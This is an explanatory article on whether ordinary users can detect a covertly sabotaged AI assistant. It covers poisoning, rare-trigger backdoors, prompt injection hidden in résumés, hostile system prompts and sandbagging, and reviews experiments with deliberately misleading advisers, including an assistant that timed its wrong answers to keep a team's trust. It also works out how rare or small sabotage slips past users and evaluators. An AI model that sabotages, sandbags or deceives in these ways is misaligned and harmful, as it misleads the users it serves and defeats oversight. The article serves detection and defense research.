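# Can ordinary users detect an AI assistant that has been covertly sabotaged?

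## What covert sabotage is and what counts as detecting it

Covertly sabotaging an AI assistant means deliberately and secretly changing it so that it works against the person using it. The altered assistant may write insecure code, give false advice or slant its recommendations, but it otherwise behaves normally. Security researchers know a good deal about how attackers make such changes. It is harder to say whether users notice them, partly because "notice" can mean several things.

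*I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (Lit, Crowder and colleagues, 2025) describes a small laboratory study of covert sabotage. Fifteen people, none of them security professionals, played new employees setting up a work laptop with the help of a company chatbot. Their five tasks, in varying order, were to choose a password, install antivirus software, configure the firewall, decide whether to encrypt the drive, and set the screen lock. The chatbot gave sound advice on the first three tasks. Then, without telling the participants or changing how the chat window looked, the researchers swapped in a second model, which they had trained to give harmful advice with plausible reasons. For instance, it recommended passwords of three or four characters, saying that modern practice no longer requires long ones.

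These participants were ordinary users, meaning people who use an assistant for a task, have no access to its internals, and have not been asked to audit it. Their task was to set up a laptop.

### Sabotage, error, bias and refusal

The nearest official term for covert sabotage is "integrity violation". In a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) uses it for attacks that make a system perform poorly on its intended objectives and produce what the attacker wants. Covert sabotage is narrower, since the harm has to fall on the user and someone has to conceal it. It is also slightly broader, because the saboteur can be an insider, such as a company that turns its own assistant against its customers.

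Sabotage is hardest to distinguish from ordinary error. In the laptop study, even the honest chatbot mistakenly told some participants that they could leave the screen unlocked for 30 minutes for convenience. Nobody had trained it to say this, but the advice was similar to that of the sabotaged model, which was to disable the lock or choose the longest delay available. A user who reads only that advice cannot tell whether it came from a mistake or from sabotage. Comparing many answers might reveal a pattern, since sabotage should consistently favor what the saboteur wants and ordinary mistakes should not, but few users keep track of answers this way.

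Bias differs from sabotage in the same way. An assistant might favor famous brands because it learned the preference from its training text, which is bias, or because a vendor planted the preference and hid it, which is sabotage. The shopping list may be the same in both cases.

Open refusal is easier to distinguish from sabotage because the user knows about it. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, contrasts the two explicitly. A model that declines all or part of a task may keep its reasons to itself, but it should make clear that it isn't helping, as a "transparent conscientious objector". It should not engage in deceptive sandbagging, which means giving a deliberately worse answer while passing it off as its best. An open refusal lets the user look for help elsewhere, which a deceived user has no reason to do.

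### The routes, and the view from the user's chair

Poisoning means planting harmful material in the data a model learns from or looks up. Developers collect training text from the open web, so an attacker can, for example, buy some of the domains on a dataset's list of web addresses and replace their content. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that nearly the same number of poisoned examples worked on models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), even though the larger ones trained on 20 times more clean data. The user never sees the assistant change. It is fluent and correct on most subjects but wrong on the poisoned one, and it will often stay wrong when the user rephrases the question. If the poison is in a document collection that the assistant searches before answering, the wrong answer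 may include a citation.

A backdoor is hidden harmful behavior that appears only when a particular input, the trigger, is present. Poisoning is one way to create a backdoor. NIST notes that the trigger has to be rare in normal use, because a common one would damage the assistant's everyday performance and make users suspicious. Users therefore see a good assistant almost all the time. Rewording the question is a natural way to check a strange answer, but it may accidentally remove the trigger. The user may then get a good answer and dismiss the strange one as a glitch.

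In a prompt injection attack, the attacker hides instructions in material the assistant will read, such as a web page, an email or a résumé, without changing the model itself. The assistant follows them because language models receive data and instructions through the same channel. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, built a hiring assistant that ranks candidates from their résumés, one of which contains a hidden note that moves its owner up the list. The recruiter sees a tidy ranking with reasons. The fault is in a file the recruiter may never open, and the assistant may rank the next batch of résumés fairly.

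A developer can also sabotage an assistant through its system prompt, the standing instructions placed ahead of the user's messages, which the user does not normally see. Companies that build products on a model routinely use system prompts for legitimate purposes, such as keeping a banking assistant on the subject of banking. Anthropic allows these operators to limit or adjust the model's help, but not to use the model against the people talking to it. A limited assistant tends to tell the user what it won't do, whereas one with a hostile prompt can look entirely helpful. Putting the same question to the same model in another company's product might expose the difference, but an ordinary user has little reason to try.

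Sandbagging is deliberately performing below one's ability. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) uses the term for a model that underperforms on evaluations to hide what it can do and so escape oversight. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes two such experiments. In one, researchers instructed a model to answer wrongly whenever the right answer might provide dangerous information, and it gave wrong answers to questions it readily answered under control instructions. In the other, a model learned that it would not be deployed if it got more than half its answers right. It did worse, and wrote in its reasoning that it needed to. Evaluators were the target in both experiments, and specialists now audit models for sandbagging. If a model sandbagged against a user, it would look like an assistant that isn't very good at that kind of task, which is easy to overlook because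 users expect weak spots.

Sandbagging is a behavior, while the others are mostly ways of introducing one. Poisoned data or a hostile prompt could each produce an assistant that sandbags. The route matters to the user mainly because it affects whether the fault may appear with a particular topic, trigger, document or product.

### Four things "detecting" can mean

Studies often report a single detection rate, and that figure can stand for any of four outcomes:

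- noticing, which is reporting that something about the output seems wrong;
- identification, which is correctly saying what is wrong;
- attribution, which is concluding that the fault is deliberate and not a mistake;
- refusing to act on the output.

People in the laptop study did not always go through these steps in order. One participant doubted the sabotaged firewall advice and professed "little confidence" in its correctness, but followed it anyway because they had no experience with firewalls. Another identified a specific problem, that a work-from-home laptop should not have its screen lock disabled, and took the last few answers "with a grain of salt". This person still concluded that the chatbot could be helpful, and never realized that anyone had compromised it. A third ignored the advice to leave the drive unencrypted, asked the chatbot how to encrypt it, and did so. This person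 avoided the harm, but it would be odd to call that detection, because they never remarked on the bad advice and rated the chatbot as trustworthy.

The detection rate depends heavily on what counts as detection. Li and colleagues asked participants afterward whether they had noticed anything "unusual or questionable" in the agent's output, and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as perceiving a risk. Among people who had seen only a one-time disclaimer, 8.6% perceived a risk by this measure, and 2.7% could also describe the attack correctly. The first figure probably overstates how many people noticed a problem, because the question prompts them to reconsider the output and "unsure" is an easy answer to give. The second is a strict measure of identification, since participants had to give some account of the underlying mechanism. A recruiter who saw only that the ranking was unfair might not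 have qualified.

*Quantifying Phishing Susceptibility for Detection and Behavior Decisions* (Canfield et al., 2016) separately measured whether people could tell that an email was phishing (a fraudulent message meant to trick them) and what they would do with it. Participants performed differently on the two tasks. They behaved cautiously, but their limited ability to detect phishing still left them vulnerable. For AI assistants, this means researchers cannot infer what users believed from their clicks, commits or settings, or infer those actions from their beliefs.

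### What makes sabotage subtle

How subtle sabotage is depends on how large each harmful change is, how often the changes occur, and how hard they are to check. These can vary independently, so readers learn little about an experiment from the word "subtle" alone.

The most visible part of sabotage is the size of the change. Lit and colleagues contrast "A password should be 3 characters long", which is coherent and harmful, with "A password is a type of dog", which is nonsense. A saboteur would avoid the nonsense, and a careful one would also avoid the three-character advice and suggest something slightly too weak. Smaller changes are harder to notice, but each one usually does less damage.

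Sabotage also varies in how often it occurs. In the laptop study it covered two whole tasks out of five, so each participant could encounter it repeatedly in one session, whereas a backdoor might activate only once in months. That single answer can then do as much harm as the saboteur wants, and the user has hundreds of good answers to weigh against it.

How hard it is to check an assistant's work depends on the task, the user and the surroundings as much as on the sabotage. Anyone can see whether a cover letter reads badly. But to discover that a travel assistant has inflated one company's fares, the user has to look the fares up, which is the work people use travel assistants to avoid. Li and colleagues call this difficulty the "verification cost", and they found that interrupting warnings helped much more when it was low. Laboratory conditions can unintentionally make checking harder.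 Participants in the laptop study had no internet access and could consult only the chatbot, so those who didn't already know what port 21 was for had to ask the same chatbot that had recommended opening it.

### Hit rates, false alarms and d′

Suppose that 25% of the people who work with a sabotaged assistant call it suspicious. This share is the hit rate. We can infer almost nothing about people's skill from the hit rate alone, because some people would call any assistant suspicious. One of Lit and colleagues' participants distrusted chatbots in general, mentioned how easily someone could maliciously seed an AI, and gave low ratings to the honest model too. Such a person will flag a sabotaged assistant whether or not they notice the sabotage. To measure skill, we also need the false-alarm rate, which is the share of honest cases that people call suspicious.

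Signal detection theory combines the two. It pictures every case as producing some amount of felt suspicion. Honest cases form one bell curve, sabotaged cases form another of the same width, and a person speaks up whenever the feeling passes a personal threshold. The distance between the centers of the two curves, in standard deviations, is the sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "dee-prime":

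d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z(p) is the point on the standard bell curve below which a share p of the area lies, so z(50%) is 0 and smaller shares give negative values. A d′ of 0 means that people cannot tell sabotaged cases from honest ones. With a d′ of 1 and a threshold halfway between the two curves' peaks, a person flags about 69% of sabotaged cases and 31% of honest ones. Lowering the threshold raises both rates but does not change d′.

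The 25% hit rate then looks very different depending on its companion:

| Hit rate | False-alarm rate | z(hit rate) | z(false-alarm rate) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 20% | −0.67 | −0.84 | 0.17 |
| 25% | 2% | −0.67 | −2.05 | 1.38 |

People with a false-alarm rate of 20% do little better than guessing. Those with a rate of 2% miss most of the sabotage, but their suspicions are worth taking seriously.

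Phishing experiments measure the false-alarm rate by mixing safe emails in with the fraudulent ones, as in the 40-email test in *Phishing vulnerability compounded by older age, apolipoprotein E e4 genotype*. In *The Geometry of Suspicion*, a 2026 phishing study, participants were broadly similar in their ability to tell phishing from safe emails (d′) but had very different thresholds for calling an email suspicious. Comparing hit rates alone could therefore have made the more suspicious participants look more skilled.

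Training can produce the same illusion. *Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025) discusses a browser game that teaches players to recognize misinformation. Early evaluations looked encouraging because players rated false headlines as less reliable after playing. Two of the three researchers then re-analyzed the data with the true headlines included. In all but two cases, they found that players had become more skeptical without getting better at telling true headlines from false ones. Seabrooke and colleagues later ran a closely matched version of one of the exceptions but varied which headlines came before the game and which after, and the improvement disappeared.

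A study without a control group given an untouched agent therefore cannot show how well people tell sabotaged agents from untouched ones. Every scenario that Li and colleagues assigned contained an attack, so there is no false-alarm rate to compare with the 8.6% of people who reported something odd. d′ would be 0 if 8.6% also reported something odd about an untouched agent, and about 0.96 if only 1% did. The low rate does establish that most people reported nothing.

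In the laptop study, participants distrusted the sabotaged chatbot in 17 of 28 ratings and the honest one in 8 of 42, a d′ of roughly 1.15. This figure needs caution because the same fifteen people supplied all the ratings, the honest model always came first, and distrusting advice falls short of suspecting sabotage. Five of the eight "false alarms" also concerned the screen lock, where the honest chatbot had given some people poor advice, so some of those participants may have been right that something was wrong. Their ratings would be false alarms only if they had also concluded that someone had tampered with the chatbot. To measure whether people attribute errors correctly, an experiment therefore needs honest assistants that make ordinary mistakes, so that participants have the chance to mistake those errors for sabotage.

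## What theory predicts: how much evidence a user would need

An honest assistant makes mistakes too, so even a careful user has to check many answers to tell it from a sabotaged one. Three short calculations suggest how many. Most of their assumptions favor the user, so the real number is probably higher.

### Detecting a fall in accuracy

Suppose that an assistant used to be right 90% of the time and a saboteur has lowered that figure to p. The user checks n answers and works out what share are correct. For an honest assistant this share varies around 90%, with a standard deviation of √(0.9 × 0.1 / n), which is 0.3/√n. To accuse honest assistants only 5% of the time, the user raises the alarm when the share falls more than 1.645 standard deviations below 90%. To catch the sabotaged assistant 80% of the time, its accuracy p must lie 0.84 of its own standard deviations below that alarm line.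 The two conditions together give

√n = (1.645 × 0.3 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (0.9 − p)

| Accuracy after sabotage (p) | Checked answers needed (n) |
|---|---|
| 80% | 69 |
| 85% | about 250 |
| 88% | about 1,470 |

In 69 answers, an honest assistant makes about seven errors and the sabotaged one about 14, so the user would raise the alarm at 11 or more. Halving the fall in accuracy roughly quadruples the number of answers the user must check. At five minutes per check, detecting a fall to 80% takes about six hours, and detecting a fall to 88% takes three working weeks.

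The calculation uses a normal approximation, which treats the share of correct answers as following a bell curve. It also assumes that errors are independent, that the user never misjudges an answer, that the new questions are no harder than the old ones and, most importantly, that the user already knows the 90% figure. To detect a fall to 80%, a user who had to estimate that figure from earlier answers would need to check about 157 answers from before the change and 157 from after it. The user must also fix n in advance. People who recalculate after every answer and stop as soon as the result looks bad will accuse unsabotaged assistants much more than 5% of the time.

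### Catching rare sabotage

A saboteur can leave overall accuracy almost untouched by corrupting only a few outputs. Let r be the share of outputs that are sabotaged, c the share that the user checks, and s the probability that the user spots the flaw when checking a sabotaged output. Each output then has a probability of rcs of leading to a catch, and the chance of at least one catch in n outputs is

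1 − (1 − rcs)ⁿ

Suppose 1% of outputs are sabotaged (r), the user checks 20% of outputs (c), and a check reveals sabotage 50% of the time when it is present (s). The chance of catching sabotage in any given output (rcs) is then one in a thousand. The user has about a 10% chance of catching at least one sabotaged output in the first 100 outputs, and about a 63% chance in the first 1,000. Each sabotaged output has a one-in-ten chance of being caught, so on average the user misses nine before catching the first.

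In this model, that average of nine doesn't depend on r. If the saboteur corrupts one output in 1,000 instead of one in 100, the average wait for a catch grows from 1,000 outputs to 10,000, but an average of nine harmful outputs still get through first. Checking more outputs does lower the average. A user who checked every output, with the same 50% chance of spotting a flaw, would let only one harmful output through on average.

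The formula assumes that the user picks outputs to check at random and that the saboteur cannot predict which ones. Real users probably check outputs that look odd or that they understand, and a saboteur can work around both habits. The formula also treats every sabotaged output as equally harmful, but a backdoor may need to work only once.

### From an error to an accusation

Suppose now that the user has found a definite error. Whether it points to sabotage depends on how common sabotage is, and on how much likelier the error is from a sabotaged assistant than from an honest one. Bayes' rule multiplies the two:

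odds of sabotage after the error = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose that one assistant in 10,000 is sabotaged, and that a sabotaged assistant is five times as likely to make an error as a normal one. Seeing one error raises the odds of sabotage from 1 in 9,999 to 5 in 9,999, a probability of about 0.05%. A user who dismisses the error as an ordinary mistake is therefore reasoning well, even if the assistant is sabotaged.

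Each further error raises the probability of sabotage, but slowly. Six independent errors would bring it to about 61% if the user saw no correct answers, but correct answers are evidence of honesty. If honest assistants get 2% of answers wrong and sabotaged ones get 10% wrong, each correct answer multiplies the odds of sabotage by 0.92, so 19 correct answers cancel one error. Errors are also often not independent, since an honest assistant that has one fact wrong may repeat the error many times.

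The calculation also leaves out a third possibility, an assistant that is honest but incompetent. It makes as many errors as a sabotaged one, so counting errors cannot distinguish the two, though a consistent slant in the errors might help. Users can protect themselves without knowing which kind they have, because spotting an error is enough reason not to act on that answer.

### Why sandbagging shows only by comparison

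A sandbagged answer may contain no errors. Code might run but more slowly than it could, or a business plan might be sound but a bit dull. A user who checks such an answer finds nothing to flag, so s in the formula for rare sabotage is zero, and the chance of catching the sabotage stays at zero however much the user checks.

A bad score reveals deliberate failure by itself only when it is well below what guessing would produce. On a test with two options per question, a person who knows nothing scores about 50%, so someone who scores 20% over many questions must know the answers and be avoiding them. Clinicians use such tests to catch people who fake memory loss or sensory problems. However, many fakers deliberately answer at random and so pass as genuine, according to *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders* (Orthey, Vrij and colleagues, 2019).

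Cacioli (2026), in *Below-Chance Blindness*, tried this approach on three small language models that were told to underperform deliberately. The questions had ten options, so guessing would score 10%. No model scored significantly below chance in any of the four subjects. The lowest score was 15.6%, from Llama-3-8B on law questions. On its own, that score suggests a model that is poor at law. It is suspicious only when compared with the 26.4% that the same model scored under ordinary instructions. Two of the models largely ignored the instruction to underperform, so they were a weak test of the method, and Cacioli notes that more capable models might avoid correct answers more systematically. Two of the three models could avoid correct answers when told explicitly to pick the least likely option, and one of them scored 2.4% in economics.

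Researchers therefore usually measure sandbagging as a gap between two scores. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* summarizes an experiment in which researchers measured each model's baseline on a standard test, prompted the model to hit a lower target, and compared the results. Models that were better at reasoning and following instructions were more susceptible.

A user could compare the assistant with another model or with an earlier version of itself. Another model is easy to find, but honest models differ in their strengths, so a weakness in one area is little evidence of sabotage. An earlier version is a better match, but the user must have saved its answers. Engineers have developed statistical tests for such comparisons. *You've Changed* (2025) compares features of two bodies of text, such as how predictable the text is to another model, to test whether the same model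 could have written both. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) tests whether a model has changed since an initial set of requests. Its method is meant for an "unprivileged user", who can send requests to a model but cannot see inside it.

Such tests can be cheap. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes an audit that detects when 10% of a provider's answers come from a substituted model. It takes a few hundred requests and costs cents in fees, and on 26 honest services its false alarm rate stayed within its target. The audit is far less work than checking hundreds of answers by hand, because it compares their wording with what a reference model would produce, so nobody has to judge whether they are right. But an ordinary user in a chat window doesn't have the reference model or anyone able to run it.

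A detected change is also weak evidence of sabotage, since honest providers change their models frequently, often without announcing it. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports 37 suspected changes across 189 services that researchers queried every hour for more than four months. Two of the providers replied that they could not share details, and one of them added that it makes changes regularly. Tests for change also cannot detect sabotage that happened before an assistant's release, because there is no honest earlier version to compare it with.

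### How well people spot deception

The 50% used so far for s, the chance of spotting a flaw, was arbitrary. Psychologists have measured related abilities, and the results are mostly discouraging.

The largest body of evidence concerns lies. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined 206 documents in which 24,483 people judged, without training or equipment, whether strangers were lying. They were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognized 47% of lies but also disbelieved 39% of truths, and their average sensitivity (d′) was 0.24. A verdict of "lie" was therefore about 1.2 times as likely for a lie as for a truth. In the attribution calculation, that would be much weaker evidence than the error in the example above, which had a ratio of five.

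People may fail to catch lies because they look for the wrong signs, or because good signs hardly exist. Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why do lie-catchers fail?*, tested both explanations in a set of meta-analyses. They found that people strongly associate deception with an impression of incompetence (a correlation of 0.59). This habit is unhelpful with a chatbot, which rarely sounds incompetent. *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* (2026) describes a nearly universal reflex to take fluent writing for competence.

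A chatbot has no face or voice to study, but this may matter less than one would expect. Bond and DePaulo found that people judging written transcripts did about as well as those who could hear the speaker, and better than those who saw only silent video. Two other differences probably matter more. A poisoned model may have learned the wrong answer, in which case it shows none of the strain of a human liar who knows the truth and has to hide it. The other difference helps users, who can look things up, unlike the judges in these studies.

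The judges also knew that some statements were lies. Timothy Levine, a communication researcher, argues in *Truth-Default Theory (TDT)* (2014) that people in ordinary life seldom consider that possibility and believe what others tell them unless something triggers suspicion. His *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy* (2021) puts the unprompted detection of lies at close to zero. The usual example is a psychology experiment in which a member of the research team poses as another participant, and the real participants almost never suspect it.

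People who are made suspicious catch more lies but also reject more truths, so their overall accuracy stays roughly the same. In signal-detection terms, suspicion lowers their threshold for calling something a lie but leaves d′, their ability to tell lies from truths, about the same. Levine argues that people do much better when they can compare what someone said with known facts, consider motives and check the claims. For AI assistants, this suggests that a user's knowledge of the subject will matter more than general wariness.

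Truth-default theory describes people dealing with other people, and believing by default makes sense there because most people are honest most of the time. Users may approach a machine differently. Many chatbots display a notice that they can make mistakes, which might make users suspect error, but probably not malice. A rival theory has no special default and holds that people weigh whatever information they have in a roughly Bayesian way. But Levine and Street (2024) point out in *Lie–truth judgments* that the two theories predict much the same behavior. Under either theory, a user with no particular reason for doubt will probably accept the assistant's answer.

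### Watching for something rare

Acting rarely may help a saboteur for a reason that is not in the formula above: people become worse at spotting things that seldom appear. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed this in 2005 with images somewhat like those baggage screeners see. Searchers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, suspected that in many of these misses, people pressed "absent" out of habit and realized a moment too late that they had seen the target. Twenty volunteers searched for a tool among toys, fruit and other objects. The miss rate rose from 10% when tools appeared in 50% of images to 31% when they appeared in 2%. Among volunteers who could correct their previous response, it rose only from 4% to 10%, which was not statistically significant. This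 is encouraging for AI users, who can usually reread an answer.

But slips don't seem to explain everything. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal work over nine months. Expert readers missed a much higher percentage of the cancers there than when they searched for the same cancers in a set where cancer was common. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls and asked them on a quarter of the trials whether their minds had wandered. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the increase in misses when targets were rare. That explanation easily applies to someone skimming an assistant's answers after two hundred good ones.

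In a game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. If s, the chance that a user notices sabotage in an output they check, fell by the same amount, and the user still checked 20% of outputs, the average number of sabotaged outputs that got through before the first catch would rise from about four to more than 17.

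Those numbers are not a forecast of how users would perform. Users have more time to look at a paragraph than a player has to look at a bag, which should help them. But the players knew what they were looking for, and ordinary users aren't looking for sabotage.

### Relying on a machine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in medicine, describes a study of it by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers gave correct ratings 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%, so expertise reduced the effect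 but did not eliminate it. The setup closely resembles covert sabotage, in which an assistant builds a good record before it causes harm.

Bad advice from a chatbot also hurt doctors' performance, though less severely. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomized trial in which 44 physicians with 20 hours of AI training diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three cases. Those physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of each group consulted the chatbot despite their AI training.

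Other studies find much less deference. Pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) gave up a correct judgment for wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. The 560 include all assessments with AI support, even those where the advice was right, so 7% understates how often wrong advice succeeded. The pathologists had also made their own estimate first, which many users of assistants never do. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared a sample from the US Military Academy with one from the general public. People in both samples rejected correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice. They accepted incorrect advice in 9.0% of cases in one sample and 3.9% in the other. Rejecting advice whether or not it is correct can protect people from sabotage, but they also lose the benefit of good advice.

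Some of this disagreement probably comes from who took part. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Experts doing tasks like those in their own jobs showed much weaker bias or none, although the mammogram study is an exception. Ordinary users fall somewhere between these two groups, because they care about the result but often lack the expertise to judge it. Effort and attitudes toward AI also matter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra work or when they held favorable views of AI.

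*Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that fluent chatbots make automation bias worse than older software did, but found no study that had tested this directly. The experiments may also make detection look too easy, because researchers planted significant errors in 30% to 50% of the cases, and a saboteur who wanted to stay hidden would plant fewer and smaller ones.

### The case that people are vigilant

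The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier thinks psychologists have greatly exaggerated human gullibility. Mercier's page *Why people are not as gullible as we think*, which summarizes the book *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), argues that people have mechanisms of "open vigilance". These weigh many cues about a message and its source, guarding against harmful beliefs while still letting people change their minds for good reasons. As evidence, Mercier points out that propaganda, political campaigns and advertising mostly fail to persuade. Mercier regards cases where people accept a false confession or a quack cure as failures of a system that generally works.

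This is a fair correction to the laboratory studies, which often remove the cues people normally use to judge a source. But much of it concerns mass persuasion, where audiences already have opinions and hear from competing sources. Someone who asks a chatbot which firewall port to open may have no opinion and no second source. The cues may also mislead users. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) argues that vigilance works less well on language models because users cannot see how the models work and because models, unlike people, probably don't use phrases such as "I'm fairly sure" consistently.

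Even a vigilant person would have reason to trust an assistant that has given hundreds of good answers. Mercier's account therefore predicts that users will catch sabotage when it contradicts something they know or when an answer plainly serves someone else's interest. It gives much less reason to expect that they will notice a small error on an unfamiliar subject, unless they later learn the right answer, as participants in some experiments with false advisers do.

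## Experiments with advisers that give false advice

People can learn to distrust an adviser that keeps misleading them, but apparently only if someone tells them the right answers. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on this with 1,057 people.

### Learning from the right answers

Participants began by answering 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rating how sure they were. One question was which way a helium balloon moves inside a car that accelerates forward (it moves forward). The researchers wanted hard questions, and students in a trial run got only 47% right, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing.

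Each participant then discussed five of the questions with "an advisor" in a text chat, and could change their answer after each conversation. The adviser was GPT-4.5, which OpenAI has since retired. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for, right or wrong, and allowed it to lie.

The researchers gave the adviser a track record by having it argue for the right answer in all, two, or none of the first four conversations. On the fifth question, which the participant had been unsure about, the adviser always disagreed with them and was right about half the time. The researchers measured how often it persuaded the participant. Participants saw the correct answer after every conversation in the first experiment (123 students) but never in the second (128 students).

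| Adviser's record | Won the last question, with feedback | Won the last question, without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% |

Without feedback, the adviser's record made no difference to how much people relied on it. With feedback, people relied less on the bad adviser, but still more than they should have. The researchers expected about 40% of these unsure participants to switch by chance, and more than that switched even when the adviser had been wrong all four times, so it was still persuading people. The closest match to covert sabotage was an adviser that had been right four times and then argued for a wrong answer. It persuaded 96% of the people in this position, though there were only 24 of them.

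Trust also started high, with little room to rise. When people got no feedback, they relied on the adviser about as much in later conversations as in the first, so its wrong advice did not reduce their trust.

The two experiments took place at different times, and their students may have differed in ways unrelated to feedback. For the third experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 420 students to get feedback or not. They also made the adviser's task harder by making the last question the one that the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average). The adviser always argued for the wrong answer. With feedback, it succeeded 67% of the time if it had always been right before and 21% if it had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference small enough to be chance. So without feedback, an adviser that had been wrong in every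 previous conversation still persuaded participants to give up a correct answer they were almost certain of about half the time.

About half of these students got a one-line hint instead of a conversation, which named the supposedly correct answer without arguing for it. Hints succeeded 17% of the time, compared with 42% for conversations. When students got feedback, a good record helped hints too. Hints then succeeded 25% of the time if earlier hints had been right and 6% if earlier hints had been wrong. A good record and a persuasive argument seem to help an adviser separately, and a sabotaged assistant can have both.

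The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers, who were other participants given the same instructions. The participants were adults from across the United States, and everyone who received advice also got feedback. Across all five questions, the model won 83% of the time and the humans 65%. On the last question, the model won 90% of the time if its record was perfect and 55% if it had been right only half the time. For humans, the figures were 51% and 45%, not a significant difference. One possible reason is that people explained even correct answers badly. When arguing for the truth, human advisers made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for GPT-5. One such statement was that Mount Everest isn't even a mile tall. A model can therefore get more credit than a person for a good record, which is useful to a saboteur who starts by giving good advice.

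The participants had more reason for suspicion than most users. The consent form said the study involved some deception, and the instructions warned that the adviser might be wrong and asked people to think critically. This makes the results without feedback more striking, although the form may have relaxed people by promising to explain everything at the end.

The students had less reason to care about being right, because the researchers did not pay them for correct answers. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants judged AI advisers more trustworthy and convincing than human ones, but donated about the same amounts whether their advice came from an AI, a person or nobody. People with something at stake might therefore be harder to persuade than the students. But the comparison is loose, because there is no correct amount to donate.

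The questions were also unusual in having only two options. An adviser that is always wrong is then as useful as one that is always right, because anyone who notices the pattern can pick the opposite answer. A real saboteur would be right most of the time, so feedback would take much longer to reveal the sabotage. The researchers also barred participants from looking anything up. Everyone in the experiments without feedback was an undergraduate at one American university, so those experiments don't show whether older or more experienced users would do better.

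### Trust that falls too late

People get feedback only after acting on bad advice, so some damage happens first. Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues (2025) measured that damage in *Learning to Lie*, where 25 teams of three university students each played 25 rounds of trivia with an AI assistant. In every round, the students answered a question individually, saw the assistant's answer, discussed it, and divided points among themselves and the assistant according to whose answer they trusted. The team scored the points it had given to whoever was right, and then saw the correct answer.

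For the first ten rounds the assistant was right 75% of the time. In the last 15 it tried to lower the team's score. Constant lying would have made the team stop trusting it, so it chose when to give a wrong answer by predicting how the team would react. For 12 teams the predictions came from a psychological model of trust, and for the other 13 they came from a model trained on data about how people assign points.

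Both groups scored lower during the attack than before it. The drop was statistically significant for the attacker that had learned from data (p < 0.01, meaning a drop this large would happen less than 1% of the time if the attack had no effect). For the other attacker, p was 0.12, so the drop could plausibly be due to chance.

The teams put fewer points on the assistant's answers as the hostile rounds went on, most clearly against the attacker that had learned from data. But Musaffar and colleagues conclude that this distrust came too late, after the assistant had done significant harm.

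Part of the delay was probably unavoidable. *Detection of Adversarial Intent in Human-AI Teams Using LLMs* (Musaffar, Singh and Bullo, 2026), a follow-up, reports that the assistant attacked in 260 of the 375 hostile rounds. If it answered wrongly in all of those rounds and correctly in the others, its accuracy fell from 75% to 31%. By the standard used earlier, someone who knew the 75% figure and kept careful count would need about eight or nine rounds to detect this drop, which is more than half of the attack.

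These students had some advantages over ordinary users. They learned the correct answer after every round, they could consult two teammates, and the researchers had told them to form an opinion of the assistant. But the experiment has two weaknesses. First, no team had an assistant that stayed honest for all 25 rounds, so although the mix of easy and hard questions barely changed, tiredness might explain some of the drop in scores. Second, a sensible team would also move points away from an honest assistant that was bad at trivia.

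A follow-up experiment tested whether several language models could tell from records of these games if the assistant was malicious. The records contained the students' chat, everyone's choices and the points, but not the questions. With ten rounds, OpenAI's o3 was right 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and it did just as well with five. GPT-4o did no better than guessing with ten rounds. With only one round, every off-the-shelf model classified every case as normal, even though the prompt asked it to look for malicious behavior. That is reasonable, since one wrong trivia answer is very weak evidence. After training on 50 example rounds, a small model caught every hostile round but also flagged about 18% of normal ones. Its training examples came from the same attackers as the test rounds, so it might not recognize a different attacker.

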